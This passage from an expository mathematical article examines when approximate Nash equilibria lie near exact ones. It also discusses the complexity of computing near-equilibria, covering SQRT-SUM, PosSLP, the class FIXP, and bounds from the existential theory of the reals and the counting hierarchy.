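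For the matching game and delta = 0.1, g is about 0.081, so every 0.08-equilibrium lies within 0.1 of the profile in which each player chooses 1 with probability 1/2. One profile that attains this value of g has the three players choosing 1 with probabilities of about 0.594, 0.6 and 0.432, and each could gain about 0.081 by switching strategy. In the one-player game with payoffs 1 and 1 − 2^-k, g is delta · 2^-k.

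The argument shows that g is positive but gives no way to calculate it. Calculating g is hard because it is the smallest value of G over a set that depends on where the exact equilibria are.

### Anderson's theorems and Scarf's warning

Etessami and Yannakakis point out that earlier remarks about weak and strong approximation seem to contradict each other. Scarf warned in 1967 that the step from a weak approximate fixed point to a strong one is not constructive in general. In 1986, however, Robert Anderson published several theorems under the slogan "almost implies near". Given a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself and any distance, there is a tolerance such that every point the function moves by less than the tolerance lies within that distance of a fixed point. For a class of smooth functions, Anderson showed that the tolerance needs to shrink only in proportion to the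 distance.

Both are right, because Anderson fixes one function and then looks for a tolerance, whereas Scarf was concerned with a procedure that must work for every continuous function, using only evaluations of that function. For each of the stretched rotations on which Scarf's algorithm gave misleading answers earlier, some grid is fine enough, but no single grid is fine enough for all of them. The theorem that no finite number of evaluations always suffices for strong approximation makes Scarf's point rigorous.

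A program that solves games can read the payoff table, but it must handle every table, so it is not enough that each game has some threshold. In the one-player games, the threshold delta · 2^-k is positive for every k but tends to zero as k grows, so no single epsilon works for all of them. This does little harm, because the game's description also grows with k. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore ask how the number of bits in the threshold grows with the size of the game.

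### Two players: polynomially many bits

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that every epsilon-equilibrium of a two-player game lies within delta of an exact one if epsilon is at most 2^-p(s). Here delta is any positive rational number, s is the number of bits needed to write down the game and delta, and p is a polynomial that is the same for every game and every delta.

The proof starts from an epsilon-equilibrium x′ and uses a linear program to find an exact equilibrium near it.

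1. Call a strategy rare if x′ gives it a probability of at most √epsilon. Every strategy that is not rare earns within √epsilon of the best response. If one fell further short, its player could move all of its probability to the best response and gain more than √epsilon · √epsilon = epsilon.
2. Round every probability in x′ to the nearest multiple of delta/2, and call the result y. The rounded numbers need not sum to 1.
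3. Look for a profile x and a number z ≥ 0, with z as small as possible, such that:
   - every probability in x is within delta/2 of the corresponding number in y;
   - every rare strategy has a probability of at most z;
   - for each player, a chosen best response to x′ is also a best response to x;
   - every strategy that is not rare earns at most z less than this best response.
4. The profile x′ itself meets all these conditions with z = √epsilon, so the smallest possible z is at most √epsilon.
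5. With two players, all the conditions are linear. A linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution that takes at most q bits to write, where q is polynomial in the size of the program. The smallest z is therefore either zero or at least 2^-q. If epsilon is at most 2^-4q, then √epsilon is at most 2^-2q, which is below 2^-q, so the smallest z must be zero.
6. When z is zero, x does not use the rare strategies at all, and all the other strategies are best responses. So x is an exact equilibrium. It lies within delta/2 of y, and y lies within delta/2 of x′.

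The proof would fail without the rounding in step 2. The probabilities in x′ could have any number of digits, or be irrational. If they appeared in the linear program, q would depend on them, and we would have to know x′ before we could choose epsilon. The rounded numbers take only about as many bits as delta.

Suppose we add a second player with a single strategy to the one-player game, so that the theorem applies, and x′ is the profile in which player 1 always plays the bad strategy. The bad strategy is not rare, and it earns 2^-k less than the good one whatever x is, so z cannot go below 2^-k. This positive optimum reflects the lack of a nearby exact equilibrium. By step 4, it can occur only if √epsilon is at least 2^-k, or equivalently if epsilon is at least 4^-k, so the bad strategy must be rare for any smaller epsilon.

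The proof also provides an algorithm. Given an epsilon-equilibrium of a two-player game with a small enough epsilon, one can construct this linear program and solve it in polynomial time to get an exact equilibrium. Cheval and colleagues used the same threshold argument for their result on correlated equilibria.

With three players, steps 1, 2 and 4 still work, but step 5 fails. The conditions now contain products of probabilities, so the bound on the optimum of a linear program no longer applies. The smallest z can be positive but far below 2^-q for every polynomial q. In the game with the bet, the profile with the wrong bet leads to such a z.

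### Three or more players: doubly exponentially small is enough

To repair the proof, we need a bound on how small a positive optimum can be when the conditions are polynomial instead of linear. Real algebraic geometry, the study of sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities, has such bounds. Schaefer and Štefankovič, in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals*, prove a convenient one. If formulas of at most L bits describe two such sets, and the sets are a positive distance apart, then that distance is at least

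2^-(2^(L+5))

They use it to classify decision problems, such as whether a game has an equilibrium in a given region, and do not discuss epsilon-equilibria. But combined with the rounding step from the two-player proof, it gives what we need.

Let x′ be an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon at most 1, and let y again be its rounded version. Let Q be the set of profiles within delta/2 of y, and consider two sets of pairs:

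- S contains every pair (x, t) with x in Q and t between 0 and 1 such that no deviation gain at x exceeds t.
- T contains every pair (x, 0) with x in Q.

If a pair belongs to both S and T, its profile is in Q and has no positive gain, so it is an exact equilibrium. Suppose Q contains no exact equilibrium. Then S and T have no point in common. Both are closed and bounded, so they are a positive distance apart, and by the theorem this distance is at least 2^-(2^(L+5)). But (x′, epsilon) is in S and (x′, 0) is in T, and these points are only epsilon apart. If epsilon is smaller than the bound, this is a contradiction, so Q must contain an exact equilibrium, which lies within delta of x′.

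The length L is polynomial in the size of the game and of delta, because each gain is a polynomial whose coefficients come from the payoff table. An epsilon of 2^-(2^poly) is therefore small enough to guarantee nearness for any number of players. The examples of approximate equilibria far from every exact one show that epsilon sometimes has to be doubly exponentially small, although the two bounds have different powers of the game's size in the exponent.

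For ordinary games, the theorem requires a far smaller epsilon than necessary. In the matching game with delta = 0.1, an epsilon of 0.08 is small enough, but the theorem would require one below 2^-(2^105) even if 100 bits were enough to describe the two sets.

A second method gives a finer bound. Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, developed it for epsilon-perfect equilibria. These are profiles that use every strategy but give a probability above epsilon only to best responses, and their limits as epsilon tends to zero are the trembling-hand perfect equilibria. For n players with m pure strategies in total and integer payoffs of at most B in absolute value, every epsilon-perfect equilibrium lies within delta of a perfect one if epsilon is at most

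min(delta, 1/B)^(n^(c·m³))

for some constant c. The proof runs as follows:

1. Write "every epsilon-perfect equilibrium lies within delta of a perfect equilibrium" as a formula about real numbers, in which epsilon is the only variable not bound by "for all" or "there exists".
2. Remove these quantifiers. A simple example is the statement "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0", which is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c. A general algorithm does this for any such formula, at the price of much larger polynomials. What remains is a combination of equations and inequalities between polynomials in epsilon alone.
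3. The truth of this combination can change only where one of the polynomials has a root. By a compactness argument like the one above, the statement is true for all sufficiently small epsilon, so it is true for every positive epsilon below the smallest positive root.
4. A nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients of at most H in absolute value has no positive root below 1/(H + 1). Bounding the size of the coefficients therefore gives an explicit epsilon.

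Etessami and colleagues call this a "free lunch" because once compactness guarantees that some epsilon works, the algebra gives a specific one without further study of the game. The same steps work for ordinary epsilon-equilibria. Their formula is simpler, with only one "for all" followed by one "there exists", as in a related lemma by Anagnostides and colleagues, so m² replaces m³ in the exponent.

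The doubly exponential smallness comes from the number of strategies, which is in the formula's exponent, while the payoffs and delta are only in the base. If the numbers of players and strategies are fixed and only the payoffs get longer, the exponent is constant, and an epsilon with polynomially many bits is enough. Accordingly, the repeated squaring in the examples where approximate equilibria are far from exact ones adds new strategies at every step.

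### Where small movement does imply nearness

The two-player proof needs only linear conditions, so its linear program also works for polymatrix games with any number of players, where a player's expected payoff from each pure strategy is linear in the other players' probabilities. An epsilon with polynomially many bits therefore guarantees nearness in these games. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that polynomially many bits are also enough to get from an epsilon-perfect equilibrium of a polymatrix game to an exact trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

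Contractions are the other friendly case. Suppose F multiplies distances by at most β, for some β below 1, and let x* be its fixed point. If F moves x by m, then

|x − x*| ≤ |x − F(x)| + |F(x) − F(x*)| ≤ m + β · |x − x*|

Subtracting β · |x − x*| from both sides and dividing by 1 − β gives |x − x*| ≤ m/(1 − β). So if β = 0.9 and the function moves x by 0.001, the fixed point is at most 0.01 away from x.

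Etessami and Yannakakis call a class of functions polynomially contracting if the contraction factor β always satisfies 1 − β ≥ 2^-q, where q is polynomial in the size of the instance. The tolerance for weak approximation then needs only about q more bits than the distance we want to guarantee. If the functions are also computable in polynomial time, strong approximation is in PPAD.

Their main example is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Two players with opposed interests move between finitely many states. In each state, both choose a strategy at the same time, and one pays the other an amount that depends on the choices. The game then either stops or moves at random to another state. The aim is to find the value of each state, which is the amount player 1 can expect from there on if both play well.

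The function F takes a list of guesses for these values. For each state, it adds the expected guess for the next state to the immediate payment and returns the value of the resulting one-round game. If the game stops with probability at least 0.1 in every round, changing each guess by at most d changes each result by at most 0.9 · d. So F is a contraction with β = 0.9, and guesses that it barely changes are close to the true values. This holds even though F is not linear and the true values can be irrational.

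Etessami and Yannakakis note that a weak approximate fixed point of such a function has no meaning of its own, so nearness is essential here. For example, suppose that a token reaches a target once a coin has come up heads k times in a row, and that every tail sends it back to the start. From anywhere, it eventually reaches the target with probability 1. If we instead guess that this probability is 0 from the start and 2^-j from the place where j more heads are needed, for every j below k, then recomputing each guess from the guesses for the next places changes only the guess for the start, which rises from 0 to 2^-k. For k = 20, that guess is off by 1, yet recomputing changes it by less than one millionth.

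This example is a special case of Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, in which players control the token at some of the places. In these games, a weak approximate fixed point is easy to find when the tolerance is constant, or even when it shrinks like 1/n^c, but such a point doesn't give even a rough estimate of the value. The functions are piecewise linear, however, and Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding an exact fixed point of such functions is in PPAD.

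### A far-off profile is an equilibrium of a nearby game

Even when a well-supported epsilon-equilibrium is far from every exact equilibrium of the original game, it is an exact equilibrium of a game in which no payoff differs from the original by more than epsilon.

To prove this, let x be a well-supported epsilon-equilibrium. For each strategy j that player i uses in x, the expected payoff falls short of the best response's by some amount between 0 and epsilon. We add this amount to player i's payoff in every row of the table in which player i plays j, and leave the other payoffs unchanged. Against x, every strategy player i uses now earns what the best response earned before, and the unused strategies earn no more than that. Changing player i's payoffs doesn't affect the other players' incentives, so we can do this for every player at once, which makes x an exact equilibrium of the new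 game.

In the profile where player 2 tosses the bent coin, player 1 earns 0.4 from choosing 0 and 0.6 from choosing 1. Suppose we add 0.2 to player 1's payoff for choosing 0, whatever the others do. Both choices now earn 0.6, so tossing a fair coin is a best response for player 1. Players 2 and 3 were already indifferent, so the profile is an exact equilibrium of the changed game.

We can halve the change by subtracting epsilon/2 from all payoffs in the new game. This doesn't affect anyone's incentives, and every payoff is then within epsilon/2 of the original. Conversely, if two games differ by at most epsilon/2 in every payoff, the difference between two strategies' expected payoffs changes by at most epsilon from one game to the other, so an exact equilibrium of one is a well-supported epsilon-equilibrium of the other. The well-supported epsilon-equilibria of a game are therefore precisely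 the exact equilibria of all the games whose payoffs are within epsilon/2 of its own.

A plain epsilon-equilibrium may need a much larger change, because it can give a small probability to a very bad strategy, whose whole payoff gap would have to be closed. Converting the profile into a well-supported one first avoids this but requires a larger tolerance.

The theorem, applied to the four-player game with the bet, shows that exact equilibria can be extremely unstable. For m = 10, the fourth player loses about 4.6 · 10^-311 by betting on the wrong strategy. Adding 10^-310 to the payoffs for the wrong bet makes it the better one. The other three players' payoffs don't change, so the new game also has a unique equilibrium, but in it the fourth player always places the other bet. A change of 10^-310 in some payoffs therefore moves the only equilibrium by a distance of 1.

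### Which kind of approximation to want

Etessami and Yannakakis argue that an approximation should be close to an exact equilibrium because economists use equilibria to predict or prescribe what rational players do. When a game has several equilibria, it is unclear which one to predict. A unique equilibrium removes this ambiguity, and they write that one "would like to be able to compute it", so they use examples with unique equilibria. Etessami and colleagues call the epsilon-equilibrium a "bad proxy" for an exact one in such games, if the exact equilibrium is what we actually want to compute.

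Anyone who estimates payoffs from data can reasonably doubt that condition. Suppose each payoff is known only to within 0.001. The true game could then be any game within 0.001 of the estimated one, and the exact equilibria of all these games are the well-supported 0.002-equilibria of the estimated game. There is therefore no special reason to think that an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is an equilibrium of the true one. If it lies far from another well-supported 0.002-equilibrium, the data do not determine which strategies the players should use.

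The same conclusion follows if players ignore tiny gains. To predict that the fourth player never places the wrong bet, we must assume that this player cares about a gain of 10^-311 of the payoff range and can calculate the other players' probabilities accurately enough to notice it. Etessami and Yannakakis themselves accept that epsilon-equilibria are of interest, because players have only a small incentive to leave them.

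In *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017) defend the use of approximate solutions in an applied problem. After a financial shock, a regulator wants to know what share of its debts each bank can pay. The shares depend on each other because banks owe each other money and have sold insurance against each other's defaults. A consistent list of shares is a fixed point, which can be irrational. The approximate solutions allow a small error in each share, and a bank whose assets roughly equal its liabilities may count as either solvent or in default. They argue that real default "is not a knife-edge decision" and that a regulator running a stress test therefore probably wants an approximate solution.

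This tolerance can produce large differences in what banks pay. If bankruptcy destroys half of a bank's assets, a borderline bank pays its creditors either everything or about half, depending on whether we classify it as solvent or bankrupt, and this may determine whether its creditors default too. Schuldenzucker and colleagues acknowledge that, for a constant epsilon, it is easy to construct networks whose approximate and exact solutions are far apart. But for a regulator with imprecise data, it is useful to know that two very different approximate solutions exist, and a single exact solution would not show this.

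Whether nearness to an exact equilibrium matters depends largely on whether the payoffs are exact. In a card game, the rules fix the stakes. If such a game has a unique equilibrium, a profile at distance 1 from it is a wrong answer to how players bet in equilibrium. The same is true when a mathematician builds a game so that its equilibrium encodes the answer to another problem. When the payoffs model a market or a conflict, their last digits are usually guesses, so it is more meaningful to require that no player can gain much by deviating.

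Another weakness of the argument from prediction is that it assumes players reach an equilibrium at all. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) studies rules that change a mixed profile continuously and without randomness, based only on the current profile. It shows that for some games no such rule leads to an equilibrium from every starting point. The main example is a two-player variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Play cannot end up on the loop from every starting point, because the loop would then have to share certain topological properties with the whole set of profiles, which, unlike the loop, has no hole.

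Milionis and colleagues slightly change the payoffs of this game to obtain a family of games in which every such rule also fails to converge to epsilon-equilibria, for epsilon up to about 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. The theorem need not apply to rules that use randomness, and some of these converge to approximate equilibria.

Convergence matters less for advising players than for forecasting their behaviour. If a mediator recommends a profile and everyone starts there, the largest deviation gain is the most any player could gain by ignoring the recommendation, regardless of where the exact equilibria are.

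## How hard is it to compute a profile near an exact equilibrium?

When the payoffs are exact and the aim is to learn how players behave in equilibrium, an algorithm should output a profile close to an exact equilibrium. Given a game with three or more players and a positive rational number delta, it should output a profile with rational probabilities within distance delta of some exact equilibrium. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that does this, even for a delta of 0.49. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that such an algorithm would also resolve a question about sums of square roots that has been open since the 1970s.

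### Why the route through PPAD fails

With two players, one can find a profile near an exact equilibrium by computing an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon small enough to guarantee nearness, but with three or more players such an epsilon can take exponentially many bits to write down. In the games built by repeated squaring, thirty squarings give player 1 only 864 strategies, but the required epsilon has more than a billion binary digits. Scarf's grid would need coordinates of about that length, so a program could not write down the coordinates of even one cell in polynomial time.

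The answer is short, since a probability that only has to be correct to within 0.01 takes a few digits. But a correct answer is hard to recognise, because a profile in which no player can gain much by deviating may still be far from any exact equilibrium. For this reason, nobody has shown that the problem is in NP, let alone in PPAD.

### Comparing sums of square roots

SQRT-SUM is the problem of deciding whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k, for given positive integers d₁, …, dₙ and k. It arises when programs compare distances, because the length of a route through points with integer coordinates is a sum of square roots.

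For example, is √14 + √15 + √29 at most 13? Rounded to three decimals, the roots are 3.742, 3.873 and 5.385, which add up to exactly 13. With more digits, the sum is about 12.99981, so the answer is yes.

Elder (2026) points out in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* that the sum can equal an integer only if every dᵢ is a perfect square, which is easy to test. Otherwise, a program can compute the roots more and more accurately until it is clear whether the sum is above or below k. The remaining question is how many digits this could take.

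In the example, one can multiply the eight numbers 13 ± √14 ± √15 ± √29. The roots cancel out of the product, which is a nonzero integer and so at least 1 in absolute value. Seven of the factors are below 26, so the eighth is at least 1/26⁷, or about 10^-10. Eleven correct decimals are therefore enough. With n roots there can be 2ⁿ factors, and the same argument shows only that exponentially many digits are enough.

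The known near misses are much less extreme. Elder cites a construction by Stefan Steinerberger of n square roots of integers up to N whose sum differs from an integer by at most a constant times N^(-c·n^(1/3)), for some fixed c > 0 and large N. Polynomially many digits are enough to detect such a gap. If someone proved that an explicit polynomial number of digits is enough for every sum, computing the roots to that many digits would solve SQRT-SUM in polynomial time.

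### The sign of a huge integer

The second problem, PosSLP, concerns arithmetic circuits. A circuit starts from 0 and 1, and each gate adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. PosSLP asks whether the last result is positive. Here is an instance with nine gates:

- 1 + 1 = 2, 2 · 2 = 4, 4 · 4 = 16, 16 · 16 = 256
- 2 + 1 = 3, 3 · 3 = 9, 9 · 9 = 81, 81 · 3 = 243
- 243 − 256 = −13

In larger circuits, we can't find the sign of the result by computing it in full, because the numbers quickly become too long to write out. Squaring 2 thirty times gives a number with more than 300 million digits. If a circuit subtracts two such numbers, comparing their leading digits may not show which is larger, because most of those digits may agree. Testing whether the result is exactly zero is much easier, because a randomised algorithm can do the whole calculation modulo a random prime, but the remainder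 doesn't determine the sign.

Eric Allender and colleagues studied an idealized machine that adds, multiplies, divides or compares two rational numbers in one step, however long the numbers are. They proved that any problem this machine can decide in polynomial time can also be decided in polynomial time by an ordinary computer with a subroutine for PosSLP. SQRT-SUM is one of these problems, so it is no harder than PosSLP.

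### A game whose equilibrium contains the answer

Etessami and Yannakakis turn any instance of SQRT-SUM or PosSLP into a four-player game with a unique equilibrium, in which a particular strategy has probability 1 or 0 depending on the answer. In a three-player version, the probability is 0 or at least 1 − epsilon, where epsilon can be any positive constant or even exponentially small.

These games keep the bet on the likelier strategy but replace the repeated squaring with other gates. For the sum above, the gates compute √14/59, √15/59 and √29/59, their total, and 13/59. Dividing by 59, which exceeds 14 + 15 + 29, keeps all values below 1. Two of player 1's strategies then have probabilities equal to a fiftieth of the total and a fiftieth of 13/59, about 0.00440671 and 0.00440678. The fourth player always bets on the second strategy, although this earns only 0.00000007 more than betting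 on the first. If the question were whether the sum is at most 12 rather than 13, the fourth player would always bet on the first.

For PosSLP, Etessami and Yannakakis first remove the circuit's subtractions, because every value has to become a probability. They keep the positive and negative parts of each result separately, so −13 becomes the pair 243 and 256. To rule out ties, they double the final result and subtract 1, which changes the pair to 486 and 513. They then multiply everything by a tiny number t, obtained by repeated squaring. Multiplying the scaled values ta and tb gives t²ab, so an extra gate divides by t to get tab.

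An algorithm that gets the betting player's probability right to within 0.49 reveals which bet is the winning one, and so solves both problems.

In games with three or more players, even a very rough approximation of an exact equilibrium is hard to compute. It is less surprising that exact comparisons are hard, such as deciding whether an equilibrium probability is at least 1/3, because the probability might be irrational and extremely close to 1/3. For Shapley's stochastic games, Etessami and Yannakakis show that deciding whether the value is at least a given fraction is as hard as SQRT-SUM, whereas approximating the value is in PPAD.

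### Not a proof of NP-hardness

Suppose that every game had a profile within 0.49 of an exact equilibrium, together with a short certificate of its closeness that a program could check quickly. For a game built from a SQRT-SUM or PosSLP instance, the certificate would also prove the answer to that instance, so both problems would be in NP. Etessami and Yannakakis think it reasonable to conjecture that PosSLP is not in NP.

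This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Nobody has shown that SQRT-SUM or PosSLP is as hard as satisfiability, so a fast algorithm for either would not imply P = NP. Nor would it give a fast algorithm for near-equilibria, because the reduction is from these problems to near-equilibria, not the reverse. *Convexity is Overrated* (Pak, 2026) gives separate proofs that another problem, finding the shortest distance between two points on the surface of a four-dimensional polytope, is as hard as SQRT-SUM and that it is NP-hard.

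Megiddo's argument, which makes NP-hardness very unlikely for epsilon-equilibria, does not carry over to near-equilibria. It needs solutions that are easy to check.

### Knowing the strategies in use does not help

In a two-player game, once we know which strategies the players use, the remaining equilibrium conditions are linear. In the games with the bet, knowing this would also reveal the answer, because only the winning bet is used.

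Etessami and Yannakakis therefore construct three-player games whose unique equilibrium uses every strategy. One strategy still has a probability either below epsilon or above 1 − epsilon, for an exponentially small epsilon, and telling the two cases apart is as hard as SQRT-SUM and PosSLP. The construction differs from the earlier one in two ways:

1. Extra gates exaggerate the difference between the two values a and b that the game compares. They replace a by (a − min(a, b) + t²) / (|a − b| + 2t²), and b by the corresponding expression. With a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and t = 0.1, the new values are about 0.917 and 0.083. Whenever a and b differ by at least t, the larger value ends up above 1 − t and the smaller one below t, but never at zero.
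2. Players 2 and 3 now both bet, in a version of matching pennies. The stakes make player 3 divide the bets in the same ratio as the probabilities of the two strategies of player 1. Both bets are therefore in use, one of them very rarely.

Etessami and Yannakakis show that computing the i-th binary digit of an equilibrium probability is #P-hard in three-player games with a unique equilibrium, if i is given in binary. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting how many settings of the variables make a formula true, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. In their games, the probability is the output of an arithmetic circuit divided by a power of 2, so its digits are those of a huge integer. But i can be exponentially large in the number of bits used to write it. A 31-bit index can refer to the two-billionth digit, which is irrelevant to an approximation within 0.01.

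### FIXP: fixed points of arithmetic circuits

SQRT-SUM and PosSLP give only a lower bound on the difficulty. Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP to describe it exactly. Problems in FIXP are given by circuits with rational constants and gates that add, subtract, multiply, divide, or take a maximum, minimum or root. Each circuit must compute a continuous function from a convex polytope, such as a cube, to itself, and the solutions are the fixed points of this function.

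For example, the fixed point of the function 1 − x² on the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies x² + x = 1, so it is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. This solution is irrational even though the circuit contains only rational numbers and no root gate.

A problem belongs to FIXP if it reduces to finding such a fixed point. Each number in the answer must come from a single coordinate of the fixed point, multiplied by one rational number and added to another, so a good approximation of the fixed point gives a good approximation of the answer. The approximation tasks form their own class, FIXP_a, which ordinary computers can handle because the answers are rational.

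Finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete, and finding a profile within delta of one is FIXP_a-complete. Membership follows because Nash's function uses only arithmetic and maximum. To prove hardness, Etessami and Yannakakis again use players as gates, but connect the circuit's outputs to its inputs. For the function 1 − x², for example, one gate computes v = x² and another computes 1 − v, which the first gate uses as x. In an equilibrium every gate must be correct, so x = 1 − x². Every equilibrium yields a fixed point, and every fixed point corresponds to at least one equilibrium.

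A fast algorithm for finding a profile near an exact equilibrium of a three-player game would therefore approximate the fixed points of every function that such circuits can compute. More players don't make the problem harder, since games with any fixed number of players reduce to games with three. The circuits don't need gates for roots or division, because Nash's function contains no roots and the function of Gul, Pearce and Stacchetti can be computed without division, by sorting. Addition, multiplication, maximum and rational constants are enough to express every problem in FIXP.

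### Without products of variables, FIXP becomes PPAD

Now suppose a circuit can add, take maxima and multiply by constants, but cannot multiply two variables or divide by a variable. Its function is then piecewise linear. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding exact fixed points of such circuits defines exactly the class PPAD.

To show that these problems are in PPAD, they combine Scarf's algorithm with linear programming:

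1. Choose m, polynomial in the size of the circuit, so that the linear program in step 3 has an optimal solution whose numbers take at most m bits. Use the reduction to END OF THE LINE to find a point y that the function moves by less than 2^-m.
2. Run the circuit on y and record which input each maximum gate selects. These choices define a region that contains y and on which the function is linear.
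3. Find the point of this region that the function moves least. This is a linear program.
4. The smallest movement is less than 2^-m, because y lies in the region. By the same threshold argument as for two-player games, it must then be zero, so the solution is an exact fixed point.

The proof of the converse starts from the fact that every problem in PPAD reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Expected payoffs are linear in such a game, so the function of Gul and colleagues uses only additions, maxima and multiplication by constants.

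This explains the divide between two and three players. With two players, the problem has rational solutions and is in PPAD. A third player introduces products of probabilities, which make the problem FIXP-complete and mean its solutions can be irrational. Polymatrix games have no such products, so for them the problem stays in PPAD with any number of players.

### Searching for an equilibrium inside a box

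Upper bounds for this problem come from the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium whose probabilities lie in given ranges is a problem of this form. The unknowns are the probabilities, which must be non-negative, sum to 1 for each player, lie in the given ranges and leave no player able to gain by deviating.

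With answers to such questions, one can close in on an equilibrium:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 1 for every probability.
2. Ask whether there is an equilibrium with the first probability in the lower half of its range. If so, keep the lower half. Otherwise, keep the upper half.
3. Repeat until the range is no longer than delta, then do the same for the next probability, keeping all the earlier ranges. Without them, different probabilities might come from different equilibria.
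4. The final box contains an exact equilibrium. Use linear programming to find any rational profile in the box, which must be within delta of that equilibrium.

Orzech and Rinard's three-player game has only one equilibrium, and the first of its three probabilities is about 0.566. The first three questions narrow the range for this probability to 0.5–1, then 0.5–0.75, then 0.5–0.625. For a delta of 2^-20, about one millionth, finding all three probabilities takes 60 questions.

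The number of questions is polynomial in the size of the game and log(1/delta). John Canny proved in 1988 that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to answer each one, so the whole search is in PSPACE. In 2010 Etessami and Yannakakis knew of no better bound.

### From PSPACE to the counting hierarchy

An improved bound from autumn 2026 uses the counting hierarchy, a series of complexity classes inside PSPACE. Its first level, PP, contains the problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm accepts with probability above one half exactly when the answer is yes. The acceptance probabilities for yes and no can be so close that repeating the algorithm does not help in practice to tell them apart. In effect, PP covers questions about whether most of an exponentially large number of cases meet some condition. At each further level, the algorithm may also call a subroutine that solves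 a problem from the level below.

Meiburg (2026) proved in *∃ℝ ⊂ CH* that the existential theory of the reals is in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. ChatGPT wrote essentially all of the manuscript, which is dated 29 September. On 6 October, OpenAI released a similar proof that places the problem in the 26th level. With Meiburg's bound, the search through boxes becomes a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a profile within delta of an exact equilibrium by calling a subroutine from the fourth level.

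The proof turns the existence of a solution into the sign of one enormous integer.

1. Adding the squares of all the equations gives a function that is never negative and is zero exactly at the solutions. After a small change, this function has finitely many critical points, where all its partial derivatives vanish. With n variables there are 5ⁿ of them, including complex ones. The system has a real solution if and only if the changed function is below a known threshold at some real critical point.
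2. Give each critical point a number that is negative if the point is real and below the threshold, and positive if it is real and not below it. Multiply all these numbers. The non-real points come in conjugate pairs, and each pair contributes a positive factor. The product is therefore negative exactly when an odd number of real points are below the threshold.
3. An even number of such points would go unnoticed. A random filter therefore discards some of them, so that with reasonable probability exactly one is left.
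4. After scaling, the product is an integer with exponentially many digits. The algorithm computes its remainders modulo many short numbers and works out the sign from them.

Combining enough of an integer's remainders can reveal its sign. For example, since 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, any integer Z satisfies Z/2 − Z/3 = Z/6. Replacing Z by its remainders modulo 2 and 3 changes the left side only by a whole number. For Z = 1 the remainders are 1 and 1, which gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and for Z = −1 they are 1 and 2, which gives 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. Meiburg uses a similar identity with exponentially many short moduli, and PP can handle a sum with that many terms. The result is a tiny positive or negative fraction, which the algorithm doubles repeatedly until its sign is detectable.

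Deciding PosSLP takes only this last step, because a program can easily evaluate an arithmetic circuit modulo a short number. Meiburg thus places PosSLP, and with it SQRT-SUM, in the second level of the hierarchy, whereas the best earlier bound for both was the fourth level. None of this yields a practical algorithm, since even the first level contains all of NP.

### Linear programming does not solve SQRT-SUM

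On 25 November 2026, Elder still described finding a polynomial-time algorithm for SQRT-SUM as a longstanding open problem, and nobody had shown that the problem is in NP. The day before, OpenAI had released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints, not on the number of digits in the data.

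The sum of the roots is at most k exactly when there are numbers xᵢ ≥ √dᵢ whose sum is at most k. These conditions are linear, but Elder points out that they are not rational data for a linear program because they contain the roots being compared. Writing xᵢ² ≥ dᵢ with xᵢ ≥ 0 removes the roots but makes the conditions quadratic.

OpenAI's paper extends the algorithm to certain problems with quadratic conditions. Elder finds that this extension applies directly to the usual encodings of SQRT-SUM only when there is a single root. These encodings belong to semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming that can express such quadratic conditions. An exact polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a semidefinite program has a solution would also solve SQRT-SUM.

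### Other FIXP-complete problems

Anonymous games show how different the two kinds of approximation can be. For n players and a fixed number of strategies, polynomial-time algorithms find profiles in which no player can gain more than n^(-1+α) by deviating, for any fixed α > 0. But *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* proves that with just three strategies, finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete. When a distance is given as part of the input, finding a profile within that distance of an exact equilibrium is FIXP_a-complete.

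Such problems also arise in fair division. In envy-free cake cutting, each person receives one connected piece of a cake, and nobody may prefer another person's piece. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding such a division is FIXP-complete if preferences can be very general, where a person's value for a piece may even depend on how the rest of the cake is cut. If slight envy is acceptable, the problem is PPAD-complete. The standard existence proofs take a limit over finer and finer grids, which a circuit cannot do. The paper gives a new proof that matches people to pieces by solving a maximum-flow problem, and it constructs a circuit component that solves this problem correctly at every fixed point.

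*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, November 2026) added three models of automated bidding, two of them with budgets. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In one of the models, each bidder has a budget and fixed bids for many items, and with some probability enters all the auctions, and otherwise enters none. In equilibrium, no bidder expects to pay more than their budget, and anyone who expects to pay less always enters. Suppose Ann bids 2 for an item, Ben bids 1 and nobody else bids. Ann pays 1 if both enter, so her expected payment for the item is the product of their probabilities of entering.

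Shimizu's hardness proof uses linear gates, with results cut off at 0 and 1, and a gate that computes 1/(1 + x), so it does not need a separate multiplication gate. The reciprocal can introduce the same irrational numbers as squaring. For example, 1/(1 + x) and 1 − x² have the same fixed point between 0 and 1, because setting either equal to x gives x² + x = 1.

Some well-known equilibrium problems are in FIXP, but nobody has proved them FIXP-hard. One is computing an equilibrium of the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, which gives people equal amounts of artificial money to buy chances of receiving the items they want.
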